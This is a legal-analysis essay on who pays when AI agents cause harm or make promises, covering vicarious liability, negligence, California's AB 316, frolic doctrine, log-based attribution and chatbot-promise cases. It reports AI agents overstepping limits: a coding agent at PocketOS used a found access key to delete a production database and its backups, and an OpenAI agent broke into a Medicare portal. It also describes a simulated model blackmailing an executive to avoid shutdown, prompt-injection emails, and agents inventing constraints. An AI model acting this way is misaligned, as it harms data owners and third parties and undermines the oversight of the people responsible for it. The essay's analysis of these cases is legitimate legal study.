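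Two experiments tested whether agents behave in ways from which a court would infer intent in a person. The first gave agents a task in fifty trials and made one approach after another fail. No agent drifted from its goal, and some switched programming languages or wrote cryptographic code by hand to get around the obstacles. In the second, which simulated 100 negotiations, the agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering, so an independent replication would be useful.

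From this, Gervais and Nay conclude that autonomy strengthens the case for making the firm pay. A principal who delegates more discretion bears more of the risk of how the agent uses it, and a broad system prompt works like a broad job description. That is a good reason for firms to answer for their agents, but the section of the Restatement (Third) of Agency they rely on concerns torts by employees. They discuss the scope of the job but not the problem that an AI agent cannot itself commit a tort. They also describe respondeat superior as treating the agent's conduct as evidence about the principal's own choices, which is closer to negligence than to vicarious liability.

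Mukherjee and Chang would use an agent's behaviour as evidence against the humans behind it. They would treat how the agent pursued goals as a proxy for intent, what it predicted as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then map who had shaped each of these, from the developer to the user. For the archive, the agent's logs might show that it had detected recent bookings in the folder, and the company's settings might show that someone had turned off a confirmation step. Because this approach looks for a wrong committed by a human, it does not need the agent to have committed one.

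Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, defends applying respondeat superior to AI by pointing to the doctrine's purpose. One reason to make employers pay is that employees often cannot, and an AI system is "inherently insolvent". She lists a suitable relationship between the superior and the subordinate, and a connection between that relationship and the harmful conduct, as what a victim would have to prove, but does not list a wrong by the subordinate.

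Dropping the requirement of a wrong would avoid the problem, but it would also make companies liable for more harm when they use agents than when they employ people. If a cyclist swerved into a self-driving van that was being careful, Lior's two conditions alone would make the delivery company pay, though it would owe nothing for an equally careful human driver. Adding Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would correct this, because the company would then pay only when the agent had behaved worse than a reasonable person.

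### How good does an agent have to be?

A human standard may be too lenient for a machine that ought to do better, or too strict for one that makes odd mistakes but fewer of them. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed that a corporation should answer for an algorithm as if the algorithm were a human employee, provided that the corporation has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. He was less confident in *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), where he set out criteria that any model of vicarious liability for algorithms should satisfy and concluded that most available models fail them, though he expected that a better one could be found.

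In *Reasonable AI* (2025), Diamantis proposed comparing an algorithm with all the people and machines that do the same task. The algorithm would be negligent if it injured people more often than that group does.

Suppose firms carry out 10,000 storage clean-ups a year. People do 6,000 of them and destroy something valuable 2% of the time, causing 120 accidents. AI agents do the other 4,000 with an accident rate of 0.5%, causing 20. The combined rate is 1.4%, so an agent that destroys something in 1% of its clean-ups is not negligent. A few years later, agents do 9,000 of the clean-ups. If the accident rates for people and agents stay the same, there are 65 accidents and the combined rate is 0.65%, so the agent with the 1% rate is now negligent. The standard therefore rises as better systems spread, which Diamantis counts as an advantage.

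His test suits cars, where someone can count accidents per mile, much better than office work, where nobody collects such figures. It also measures the system's overall record rather than the particular act. A driver who has driven safely for twenty years is still careless when he runs a red light, and his employer pays. Under the combined rate, the client could lose its archive through a mistake that would be careless in any clerk and recover nothing, because the agent had handled most other clients' files well. That rule might still encourage firms to use the safer system, but it would remove much of the protection that vicarious liability gives individual victims.

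### Making the agent a legal person

The argument would also fail if an AI agent were a legal person, because it would then owe duties and could break them. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually have the status of "electronic persons". The suggestion has not become law, and the American states that have legislated on AI personhood have moved to rule it out.

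Making the agent a legal person would not by itself ensure that the client is paid. If the agent were the travel company's employee, the company would be liable for its wrongs and the client could collect the full $100,000. If the company instead hired the agent as an independent contractor, the company would usually owe nothing, and the client would have a valid claim only against the agent, which might have just $2,000.

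Legislators could prevent this by requiring every AI person to carry insurance or by making whoever deployed it liable as well. But the travel company would probably end up paying the premiums, so requiring the company to insure itself would have the same effect. Legislators could also make the deploying firm liable without first creating a new kind of person.

An owner may not need new legislation to set up an AI-run company with too few assets to pay its debts. According to Gervais and Nay, AI systems can already lawfully operate limited liability companies in several American states without continuous human oversight. Courts sometimes make owners pay the debts of such a company, but a victim has to persuade the court in each case.

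The law already recognises many non-human persons, which supporters of personhood for AI agents can cite as precedent. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), looks at examples from Roman corporate bodies to modern companies, Hindu idols, rivers and the waqf, an Islamic endowment. All of them have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An idol can own a temple's land, for example, but a person manages it. An AI agent can act without such a person, and sometimes nobody identifiable is responsible for it. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient and that lawmakers should concentrate on enforcement.

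The law on animals shows another way to protect victims without creating a new legal person. Gervais and Nay note that it makes keepers pay for harm by wild animals, and by tame ones they know to be dangerous, without supposing that the animal did wrong. A similar rule for AI would make the travel company pay if it knew that its agent tended to delete files still in use, even if it had taken precautions. Huberman thinks such strict liability does not suit machines that may be safer than the people they replace. His objection is weaker against a rule limited to known defects, because the travel company would be keeping an agent it knew was worse than it should be.

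### The firm's own carelessness

The client does not need to rely on vicarious liability if the travel company was itself careless. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is liable for harm caused by its negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". But the Restatement classes computer programs as instruments, so it is doubtful that the section as written covers AI agents.

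Treating the AI agent as an employee could also bring back the original problem, because some American courts allow a claim for negligent supervision only if the employee committed a wrong. The Iowa Supreme Court held in 1999 that an employer is not liable for failing to prevent conduct for which the victim could not have sued the employee. The client would do better to describe the agent as equipment. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI notes that people in the state are already responsible for injuries they cause by lack of ordinary care "in the management of their property or person". A company that runs a badly configured program on its clients' files fits that description.

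The travel company could have been careless at several points. It might have bought an agent that nobody had tested on file management, or let the agent delete anything in storage when the task only required moving files. It might also have turned off the storage system's recovery period, or ignored a log showing that the agent had deleted the wrong folder a month earlier. A jury does not need to know why the agent deleted this folder to decide that the company should have limited what the agent could delete.

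The company's best defense is that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. Huberman takes this defense seriously, because learning systems can behave in ways that neither designers nor users can predict, and negligence law covers only foreseeable risks. Lior answers that the result depends on how generally a court describes the risk. The exact steps that destroyed the archive may have been unforeseeable, but everyone knows that agents sometimes pursue a task in ways their users did not want. She argues for the general description, since companies could otherwise escape liability because their own systems are unpredictable.

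Gervais and Nay add that evidence about how agents behave makes it harder for firms to plead ignorance. After the April 2026 case of the deleted production database, a firm that gave an agent unrestricted access to its files would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen such a loss.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that ordinary tort law can handle most of these cases. He criticises scholars who assume that AI is unlike anything before it. Proving that a particular AI decision caused a loss can be hard, but so can proving that a particular treatment caused a patient's decline, and courts have long dealt with medical cases. He would make limited changes for very complex systems and for systems that mostly benefit people other than their operators, where full liability might discourage useful work.

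Proving carelessness is still expensive when the firm holds the evidence. Gervais and Nay suggest that a court could draw conclusions against a firm that controlled an agent but cannot explain what the agent did. That would give firms a reason to keep logs. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) advises firms to preserve records of an agent's permissions, approval steps and testing, because these can also help their defence by showing that they supervised the agent reasonably.

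The UK taskforce's statement also leaves claimants several routes. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that a developer or deployer could be liable in negligence for harm caused by an AI system acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. An employer can also be vicariously liable for a human employee who used AI carelessly. In the archive case, this might be the employee who told the agent to delete everything unopened for a year and forgot to exclude clients' folders.

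English law also recognises a few duties that a party cannot pass on to anyone else. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals. If a defect in a diagnostic tool bought from a developer harms a patient, the trust is liable even if it used the tool carefully, though it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. These duties typically protect people such as patients, prisoners and schoolchildren, so they would probably not help a business that had lost its files.

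The gap that remains is easiest to see by comparing the clerk and the agent on different versions of the facts:

| What went wrong | A human clerk deleted the archive | The AI agent deleted it |
|---|---|---|
| The company gave the doer needless deletion rights and kept no backups | The company pays | The company pays for its own negligence |
| An employee gave a careless instruction | The company pays for that employee's negligence | The company pays for that employee's negligence |
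| The company and its staff took reasonable care, but the doer got around the safeguards | The company pays for the clerk's negligence | The client bears the loss, if the taskforce is right |

Only the last row differs. It may describe a minority of accidents while firms are still careless with agents, but it could describe a larger share as firms improve their safeguards. The better-run companies would then have the most to gain from replacing clerks with agents, which would be a strange result.

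The table applies only if negligence law covers lost data. Courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence, and the parties can dispute whether deleted files count as damaged property. The client's contract with the travel company may therefore matter more. If the company promised to keep the archive safe, it broke that promise whether a clerk or an agent deleted the files, and the client does not have to show that the agent did anything wrong. If the company promised only to take reasonable care, whether anyone was careless matters again. The contract may also cap the damages well below $100,000.

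### California rules out one defence

California addressed part of this problem with Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025. The bill added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026. When someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, the defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

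The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It easily covers the travel company's agent, the model underneath it and the vendor's product.

Amendments in September 2025 clarified that a defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Lee and colleagues call the statute narrow and stress that it does not create strict liability.

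In the archive case, the travel company could not argue in its defence that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the deletion, or that the vendor had shipped a faulty product. The barred argument overlaps with the one about foreseeability, since the agent's independence is usually what makes its behaviour hard to foresee. A judge may have to let the company's experts explain how the agent came to choose the folder, while telling the jury that the agent's independence does not excuse the company.

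The statute probably also prevents the company from shifting some of the blame to the software. A jury can divide fault among people and entities, and an AI agent is not a person and is unlikely to count as an entity. The jury would probably have to divide all the fault among the others involved, for example by assigning 70% to the travel company and 30% to the vendor.

AB 316 does not stop a company from arguing that an agent cannot commit a tort. A company that argues this is claiming that the client has failed to prove an element of vicarious liability, not offering the agent's autonomy as a defence, and AB 316 leaves those elements unchanged. If the company and its staff were careful, the client would have to persuade a California court to adopt a rule like Huberman's or to treat the deletion as the company's own act.

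## Control and scope: where the sponsor's responsibility stops

If a court accepted Huberman's proposal, a firm could be liable for the careless acts of an AI agent it deploys. That liability would still need limits, because employers are not liable for everything their workers do. An employer is usually not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, or for those of an employee pursuing private business instead of doing the job. Judges identify contractors by asking how much control the employer has over the work, and private business by asking whether the act fell within the scope of employment.

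### The control test

Courts classified the sculptor James Earl Reid as an independent contractor by looking at who controlled how the work got done. They use the same test to decide who pays when a worker injures someone.

Two American lawsuits over petrol stations came out differently because the oil companies had different degrees of control over the operators. In *Humble Oil v. Martin* (1949), a customer left her car at a station in Texas, and it rolled into the street and hit a man and his two daughters. Humble argued that the station's operator was an independent contractor. The Texas Supreme Court disagreed, because Humble set the opening hours, paid much of the running costs and could require the operator to take on further duties. In *Hoover v. Sun Oil* (1965), a fire at a station in Delaware injured customers. Sun's representative visited regularly and gave advice, but the operator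 could ignore it, chose his own hours, and kept the profits or bore the losses. The court held that Sun was not liable.

### Detours and frolics

Once a court has found that the worker was an employee, it asks what the employee was doing when the harm occurred. The usual terms come from the English judge James Parke in *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which a cart knocked down a pedestrian in London. The driver may have gone out of his way to visit a friend. Parke told the jury that the master had to pay if the driver had made a detour while on his master's business, even against the master's implied commands, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". The jury awarded the pedestrian £30.

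A detour is a small departure from the job, and a frolic is a complete one. In *Riley v. Standard Oil* (1921), Standard Oil sent a driver from its mill to collect paint. He loaded the truck, then drove about four blocks the wrong way to leave scrap wood at his sister's house, and ran over a boy on the way back. New York's highest court allowed the jury to hold Standard Oil responsible because the driver had finished his private errand and was returning to the mill with the paint.

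Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, employees act within the scope of employment when they do work the employer assigned or engage in conduct subject to the employer's control. They act outside it during an independent course of conduct "not intended by the employee to serve any purpose of the employer".

The leading British case on this limit is *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning. When the company gave him its payroll records to pass on to outside auditors, he kept a copy and published the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because it was not enough that the job had given Skelton the opportunity to do harm. The judges contrasted an employee "engaged, however misguidedly, in furthering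 his employer's business" with one who pursues only his own interests, and Skelton had been pursuing a vendetta against his employer.

### Supervising less to owe less

Applied carelessly to AI agents, the control test would reward firms for exercising less control. Kolt quotes this objection from a 2021 article by the legal scholar Matthew Oliver. If a principal's liability depends on how much control it exercises, a more autonomous agent makes liability less likely, so operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Kolt also cites Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who treat greater autonomy as a reason to apply agency law to a system. On these views, the autonomy that brings a system within agency law also helps its operator avoid liability. Simon Chesterman, also cited by Kolt, argues that agency law stops being useful at the point where an AI system's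 speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

The incentive is easy to calculate with the figures used earlier for the clerk. Suppose a staff review of the agent's planned deletions costs the travel company $800 and cuts the chance of losing the client's $100,000 archive from 2% to 0.5%. The company's expected cost depends on the rule:

| When the company is liable | Expected cost without the review | Expected cost with the review |
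|---|---|---|
| Only if it exercised control | $0 | $1,300 |
| If it had the right to control the agent | $2,000 | $1,300 |
| Only if it supervised unreasonably | $2,000 | $800 |

Under the rule in the top row, the company skips a review that would save its client $1,500. Either of the other rules makes the review worthwhile.

Part of the answer is in section 7.07 of the Restatement, under which a worker can be an employee if the principal merely "has the right to control" how the work gets done, whether or not it uses that right. The travel company can rewrite the agent's instructions, narrow its permissions or shut it down in the middle of a task. Few employers have that much power over a human clerk, and the company keeps it even if it ignores the agent for a month. Humble Oil lost its case partly because of powers it had reserved for itself in its contract.

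A company could still try to give up its right to control an agent by buying one whose vendor fixes all the settings. But it would decide which files the agent could reach and when to switch it off, so it would rarely have as little control as Sun Oil had over its station.

A negligence claim answers the objection more directly, because it treats failure to supervise as the wrong. If a reasonable firm would have reviewed the deletions, the company is liable for skipping the review. But if the company has been careful, the client bears the remaining 0.5% risk. The client also has to prove what reasonable supervision means for a system that may take thousands of steps overnight.

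Kolt suggests instead assigning responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The evidence would include access to safety tests, the ability to change how the agent works, and technical and financial means. A firm could not reduce its responsibility by ignoring what the agent does, since it would still be able to prevent harm. The drawback is that the resources test will always count against a rich company, however little it had to do with the accident.

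### Can an agent be on a frolic?

The word "intended" in section 7.07 is hard to apply to an AI agent. Skelton acted on a grudge, and Standard Oil's driver made a detour to his sister's house, but an agent tidying storage has no private purpose. If a frolic requires one, an agent can hardly ever be on a frolic, and even its strangest mistakes are bad ways of doing the assigned job. A court would then treat them like the mistakes of an employee who misguidedly tries to further the employer's business.

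Cases where an outsider deceives the agent are harder. Mallesons' *Agentic AI* (2026), an Australian law firm's guide, warns that outsiders can use a malicious email to trick an agent into sending them confidential information. The agent then serves the outsider's purpose, but it is more like a clerk who gives a file to a caller posing as the manager than a clerk who takes a bribe. The deceived clerk believes he is doing his job, so his employer cannot call it a frolic.

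In a simulation that Mallesons also describes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. The law firm calls the example extreme and arguably somewhat artificial. If something similar happened in a real company, the blackmail would serve no purpose of the company's, and a human employee who did it to keep a job would probably be on a frolic. The victim could sue that employee, but if a court gave the company the same defence for an AI agent, the victim would have nobody to sue for the agent's act unless a person or company had been careless.

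The frolic rule also protects employers from the consequences of their workers' private lives. A travel company cannot control what its copywriter does on a day off, and it makes no money from it. An AI agent has no private life, and everything it does happens on computing resources that the company started, with access that the company granted. This is a good reason to refuse the frolic defence when the agent itself departs from its task.

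The defence still makes sense for the people who use the agent. If the marketing employee has the company's agent harass a former partner, the employee is on a frolic and the agent is the instrument. A thief who steals the company's login and uses the agent for his own fraud is not working for the company. In both cases, a court can examine a human's purposes without considering the agent's.

Mallesons similarly advises organisations to assume that they will be liable for what their AI agents do. Employers are usually not liable for what employees do outside their job, nor principals for what agents do outside their authority, but AI agents are IT systems, so legally they are neither employees nor agents.

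### Sorting cases by the interaction log

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) gives the frolic rule a larger role. Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains acting together in terms of plans that fit into one another. Yao argues that users rely on an AI agent as though it shared a plan with them, but doesn't claim that it truly does. On this view, courts can look for the point where the agent's steps departed from the plan the user authorised.

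Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction and matches each to existing law:

- **Pure tool use:** the person controls each step, as with a calculator. The ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings apply.
- **Collaborative planning:** if the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, the control test applies, and the agent resembles an independent contractor. If the agent gives advice and the person carries it out, the rules on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation apply.
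- **Autonomous drift:** the agent replaces the person's goal with another one. Yao calls this a "computational frolic", for which the user owes nothing and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

The evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, outputs, tool calls and approvals. Courts would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident, by asking of the log:

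- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for instance by being irreversible or affecting outsiders, without anyone's confirmation?

An unauthorised step that is connected to the goal counts as collaborative planning, and a step with no connection to the goal counts as drift. The last question identifies steps the system should have asked about first, and does not affect the classification.

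In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship served the goal he had set, so the case is collaborative planning, but he had never approved it. Yao would assign responsibility to the developer or deployer that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

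### The deleted archive under three instructions

Responsibility for the travel company's lost archive depends heavily on what the employee told the agent to do. Suppose first that the employee types "delete the folder called Old Drafts" and the agent does exactly that, but the client's archive was inside. Here the agent is purely a tool. The employee should have checked the folder, and the company is liable for the employee's carelessness under the ordinary rule. If the software had deleted a different folder, the client would have a case against the vendor for a defective product.

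Suppose the employee types "free up some space in our storage" and the agent deletes the archive because nobody has opened it for a year. The log shows a human goal and a clear connection between that goal and the deletion, so this is collaborative planning. The deletion is also irreversible and harms an outsider, and the agent does not ask anyone first.

Under the independent contractor rule for humans, the company would usually owe nothing, because the employee controlled the goal and left the means to the agent. Oliver's objection applies again, since a vaguer instruction leaves the company with less control. Yao avoids this result by passing liability to whoever built or deployed an agent with so few constraints. The travel company can therefore still be liable because it deployed the agent, and so can the vendor if its product offered no way to require confirmation. The contractor comparison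 then explains little of the company's liability, which comes from setting up the agent badly.

Finally, suppose the instruction was "list which clients use the most storage, and change nothing", and the agent deletes the archive anyway. If nothing in the log connects the deletion to the list, Yao would call it drift. The company, as user, would not be liable for the agent's act, and the client would have to seek compensation from the vendor. American product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the client might recover nothing.

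The outcome would be different for a human clerk who was told to change nothing but deleted files while making the list. The clerk would have disobeyed an order at work, and Parke's jury instruction of 1834 already made the employer liable for that. The rule for drift better suits Yao's main example, a companion chatbot that moves by itself towards encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm. That user is the victim, so holding them responsible would be absurd, but a firm that puts an agent to work on other people's files is in a different position.

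The classification can also depend on a single line in the log. If the log of the third case contained the note "disk full, removing old files to finish the list", the deletion would be connected to the goal and would count as collaborative planning. But a language model can easily produce such a line, and Kolt points out that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it operated. Records of tool calls and permissions are therefore better evidence than the agent's explanations.

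Yao acknowledges another weakness, that the company most likely to be sued often keeps the log. Courts could hold missing or selective records against that company, as Gervais and Nay also suggest, or make it prove it was not at fault. Developers would also have to build agents that ask before high-risk steps, show how certain their advice is and check during long tasks that they are still doing what the user wanted. Yao has not yet tested the framework against court decisions, and concedes that users may come to approve every request out of habit.

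### PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software firm. According to *AI and the Law*, a briefing by the law firm Wilk Auslander, the agent ran into a login problem on 24 April. It found an access key in a configuration file and used it to reach PocketOS's cloud platform, where it deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS recovered its data because the cloud provider had disaster backups that the agent had not reached.

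After the deletion, the agent wrote a "confession" that it had violated every principle it was given. The confession is weak evidence, because a model can generate an apology whether or not it describes what went wrong. The founder said "systemic failures" had made the deletion inevitable, which is a complaint about how people had set up the systems.

The agent was trying to get past an obstacle in its assigned work, so by human standards it was not on a frolic, even though it chose a disastrous means that nobody had approved. In Yao's terms, this was collaborative planning. But the main victim was PocketOS, the deploying firm, and a firm cannot be vicariously liable to itself. The scope of the agent's job would have mattered if PocketOS's customers had lost their data for good and sued. Any claim by PocketOS against its suppliers would have depended on its contracts and on whether their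 products were defective.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body.

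OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public. It reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". A lack of authority would not end an employer's liability. If a human researcher had broken into the portal to finish an assigned report, a court could well find that the researcher, unlike Skelton, was serving the employer's purposes. The usual argument about whether to blame the developer or the deploying firm doesn't arise here, because OpenAI was both.

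The incident also shows the limits of relying on logs. OpenAI had the records from June but didn't identify the breach until August, and the Australian government learned of it only when OpenAI chose to write. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) found the timing and method of that disclosure inadequate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI had by then introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

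In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety rules or failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law.

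The government also accepted recommendations to consider reforming the criminal law, with a suggested offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply when an AI model engages in harmful conduct and its developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that the agent was doing its assigned work, and a company that supervised less would be easier to convict. As described, though, the offence covers only the developer, so it would not apply to a travel company running somebody else's agent.

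## When an AI agent's words bind the firm

The travel company's AI agent promised a customer a $600 refund. The promise caused no damage, so the company owes the money only if the promise counts as its own. If a human clerk had made the promise, the answer under agency law would depend on what the company had told the clerk and what it had led customers to believe. Most legal authorities hold that software cannot be an agent in this sense, but the company may still have to pay.

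### How a human agent commits a principal

Human agents have actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to act as they do. If the travel company tells a buyer to reserve twenty hotel rooms in Lisbon for up to $150 a night, and the buyer does so, the company owes the hotel for the rooms.

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that apparent authority requires an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that this belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company hired singers for recitals and told its agent to promise payment only out of each recital's takings. The agent instead promised unconditional fees, which were normal in the music business. The singers could not have known about the private instruction, and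 the company had to honour the agent's promise.

The outsider's belief has to be reasonable, though. In a 2006 case, a man used a Recovery Express email address to buy scrap railcars, and his check bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The judge reasoned that if an email address were enough to bind the company, a night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president.

Ratification happens after the event. Suppose a travel company employee with no authority to make purchases reserves forty hotel rooms. A manager learns of the deal and its terms, then sells the rooms to customers. The company has then ratified the deal and must pay the hotel as if it had approved the purchase in advance.

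### What the agent owes in return

A human agent owes the principal loyalty, care and obedience. An agent who takes a secret commission from a hotel must hand it over to the principal, and one who ignores a spending limit can be liable for the resulting loss. Edison's company could have tried to recover the singers' fees from its agent.

The agent can also owe money to the outsider. People who claim to act for someone else implicitly promise that they have the authority. If they lack it, and the principal owes nothing, the outsider can claim against them. The railcar seller still had a claim against the man who wrote the emails.

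An AI agent, which has no money, can offer neither protection. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, argues that the agent's loyalty is also divided. The model's trainer, the company hosting it, the developer of the product and the user all give it instructions, and the developer's instructions can override the user's for safety reasons. The paper doesn't recommend complete loyalty to the user, because that would produce an agent willing to carry out illegal orders. But if a travel company's booking agent favours its vendor's partner hotels, the company has no disloyal employee to sue and has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

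### Software as an instrument

The Restatement (Third) of Agency classes computer programs as instruments because only a person, as defined in section 1.04, can be a principal or an agent. DeMott compares a program that makes deals to a typewriter or a fax machine. In her view, if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, the user faces the same consequences as with any other faulty machine. She also rejects the comparison with an employee on a frolic.

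On this view, the firm made the promise itself, using a tool, so a court doesn't have to ask whether the tool had authority. The test for actual authority would be hard to apply anyway, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed.

The instrument rule can bind a user more tightly than agency law would. A human assistant who agreed to the Davos sponsorship in Yao's example would have had no actual authority to spend so much, and the organisers might have had no good reason to think otherwise. But if the software was only a tool, the acceptance was the user's own. The English law firm Cripps takes this position on terms and conditions, saying that an AI system's acceptance binds a user who never saw the terms, provided that the seller has taken reasonable steps to disclose them.

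The typewriter comparison is weak here because a typewriter prints the words its owner chose, whereas the AI agent picked the sponsorship. A better reason to hold the user to the deal is that the user gave the agent the means to make it and, unlike the organisers, could have set a spending cap. But a contract depends on how a reasonable recipient would understand the message, so the organisers would have a weaker claim if they had cause to doubt that the user wanted the deal.

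### What "legally attributable" leaves open

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model American statute that covers contracts made by software. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. UETA calls a program that acts without an individual's review an "electronic agent" but does not treat the program as a person.

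Under Section 14, as printed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated transaction*, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. A program and a person can also form one.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie reads this condition as leaving courts to decide when attribution is appropriate.

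UETA offers little more guidance. Under the Texas Legislature's *Attribution and Effect of Electronic Record and Electronic Signature* (2007), which enacts section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which mostly restates the question. The answer was easy for an ordering system that followed fixed rules, because somebody had written the rules. UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool that works within the limits of its programming. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that act autonomously, and they left courts free to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

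The open question is whether a promise is still the firm's act when nobody programmed it and the firm's instructions forbade it. The instrument rule suggests it is, and so does the comparison with Edison's agent, whose private instructions made no difference to the singers. Customers likewise can't see a line in a system prompt that forbids refunds.

UETA lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with a firm's program, such as ordering ten tickets instead of one, if the program gave no chance to correct it and the person meets certain conditions. A firm whose own program makes the error has no such right under UETA and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

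### The airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. A chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

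Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all of it. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

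Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02. Of this, C$650.88 was the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, and the rest was interest and fees.

He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care that its chatbot's statements were accurate. He did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have a defence. The airline also weakened its case by relying on contract terms that it never produced. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other law scholars, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The ruling shows how a court is likely to respond when a company denies responsibility for its own website, but it doesn't settle when an AI agent's promise is a contract.

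### Promises and purchases in 2026

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026. A general-purpose AI app had invented a campus when a user asked about a university. When the user objected, the app offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if its answer was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued, claiming 9,999 yuan according to City News Service, and lost. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

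According to Sixth Tone, the court gave two reasons. An AI system has no civil legal status, so it cannot express a legally binding intention of its own, and the developer had not authorised it to express the company's intentions. On the first reason alone, no firm would be bound by any promise its software makes, even one the firm wanted to keep. The second reason is narrower and more persuasive. The app's developer had offered a tool for finding information, and a reader could hardly think the company had decided to bet 100,000 yuan on a campus address being correct. The travel company, by contrast, put its agent in a chat window to deal with customers' requests.

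Some disputes never reach a court. In 2026, a BMW dealership's chatbot in Toronto, called Quinn, offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car. *It's okay to stub your toe* (Canadian Auto Dealer, 2026) reports that Quinn had confused the price with the balance of his loan. The dealership withdrew the offer, then reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC called. According to The Drive, the dealership's real offer was about C$20,000, and the customer hadn't known he was negotiating with software. He could reasonably believe Quinn's offer was genuine, since the price was high but not absurd and the dealership had given the chatbot a salesperson's job.

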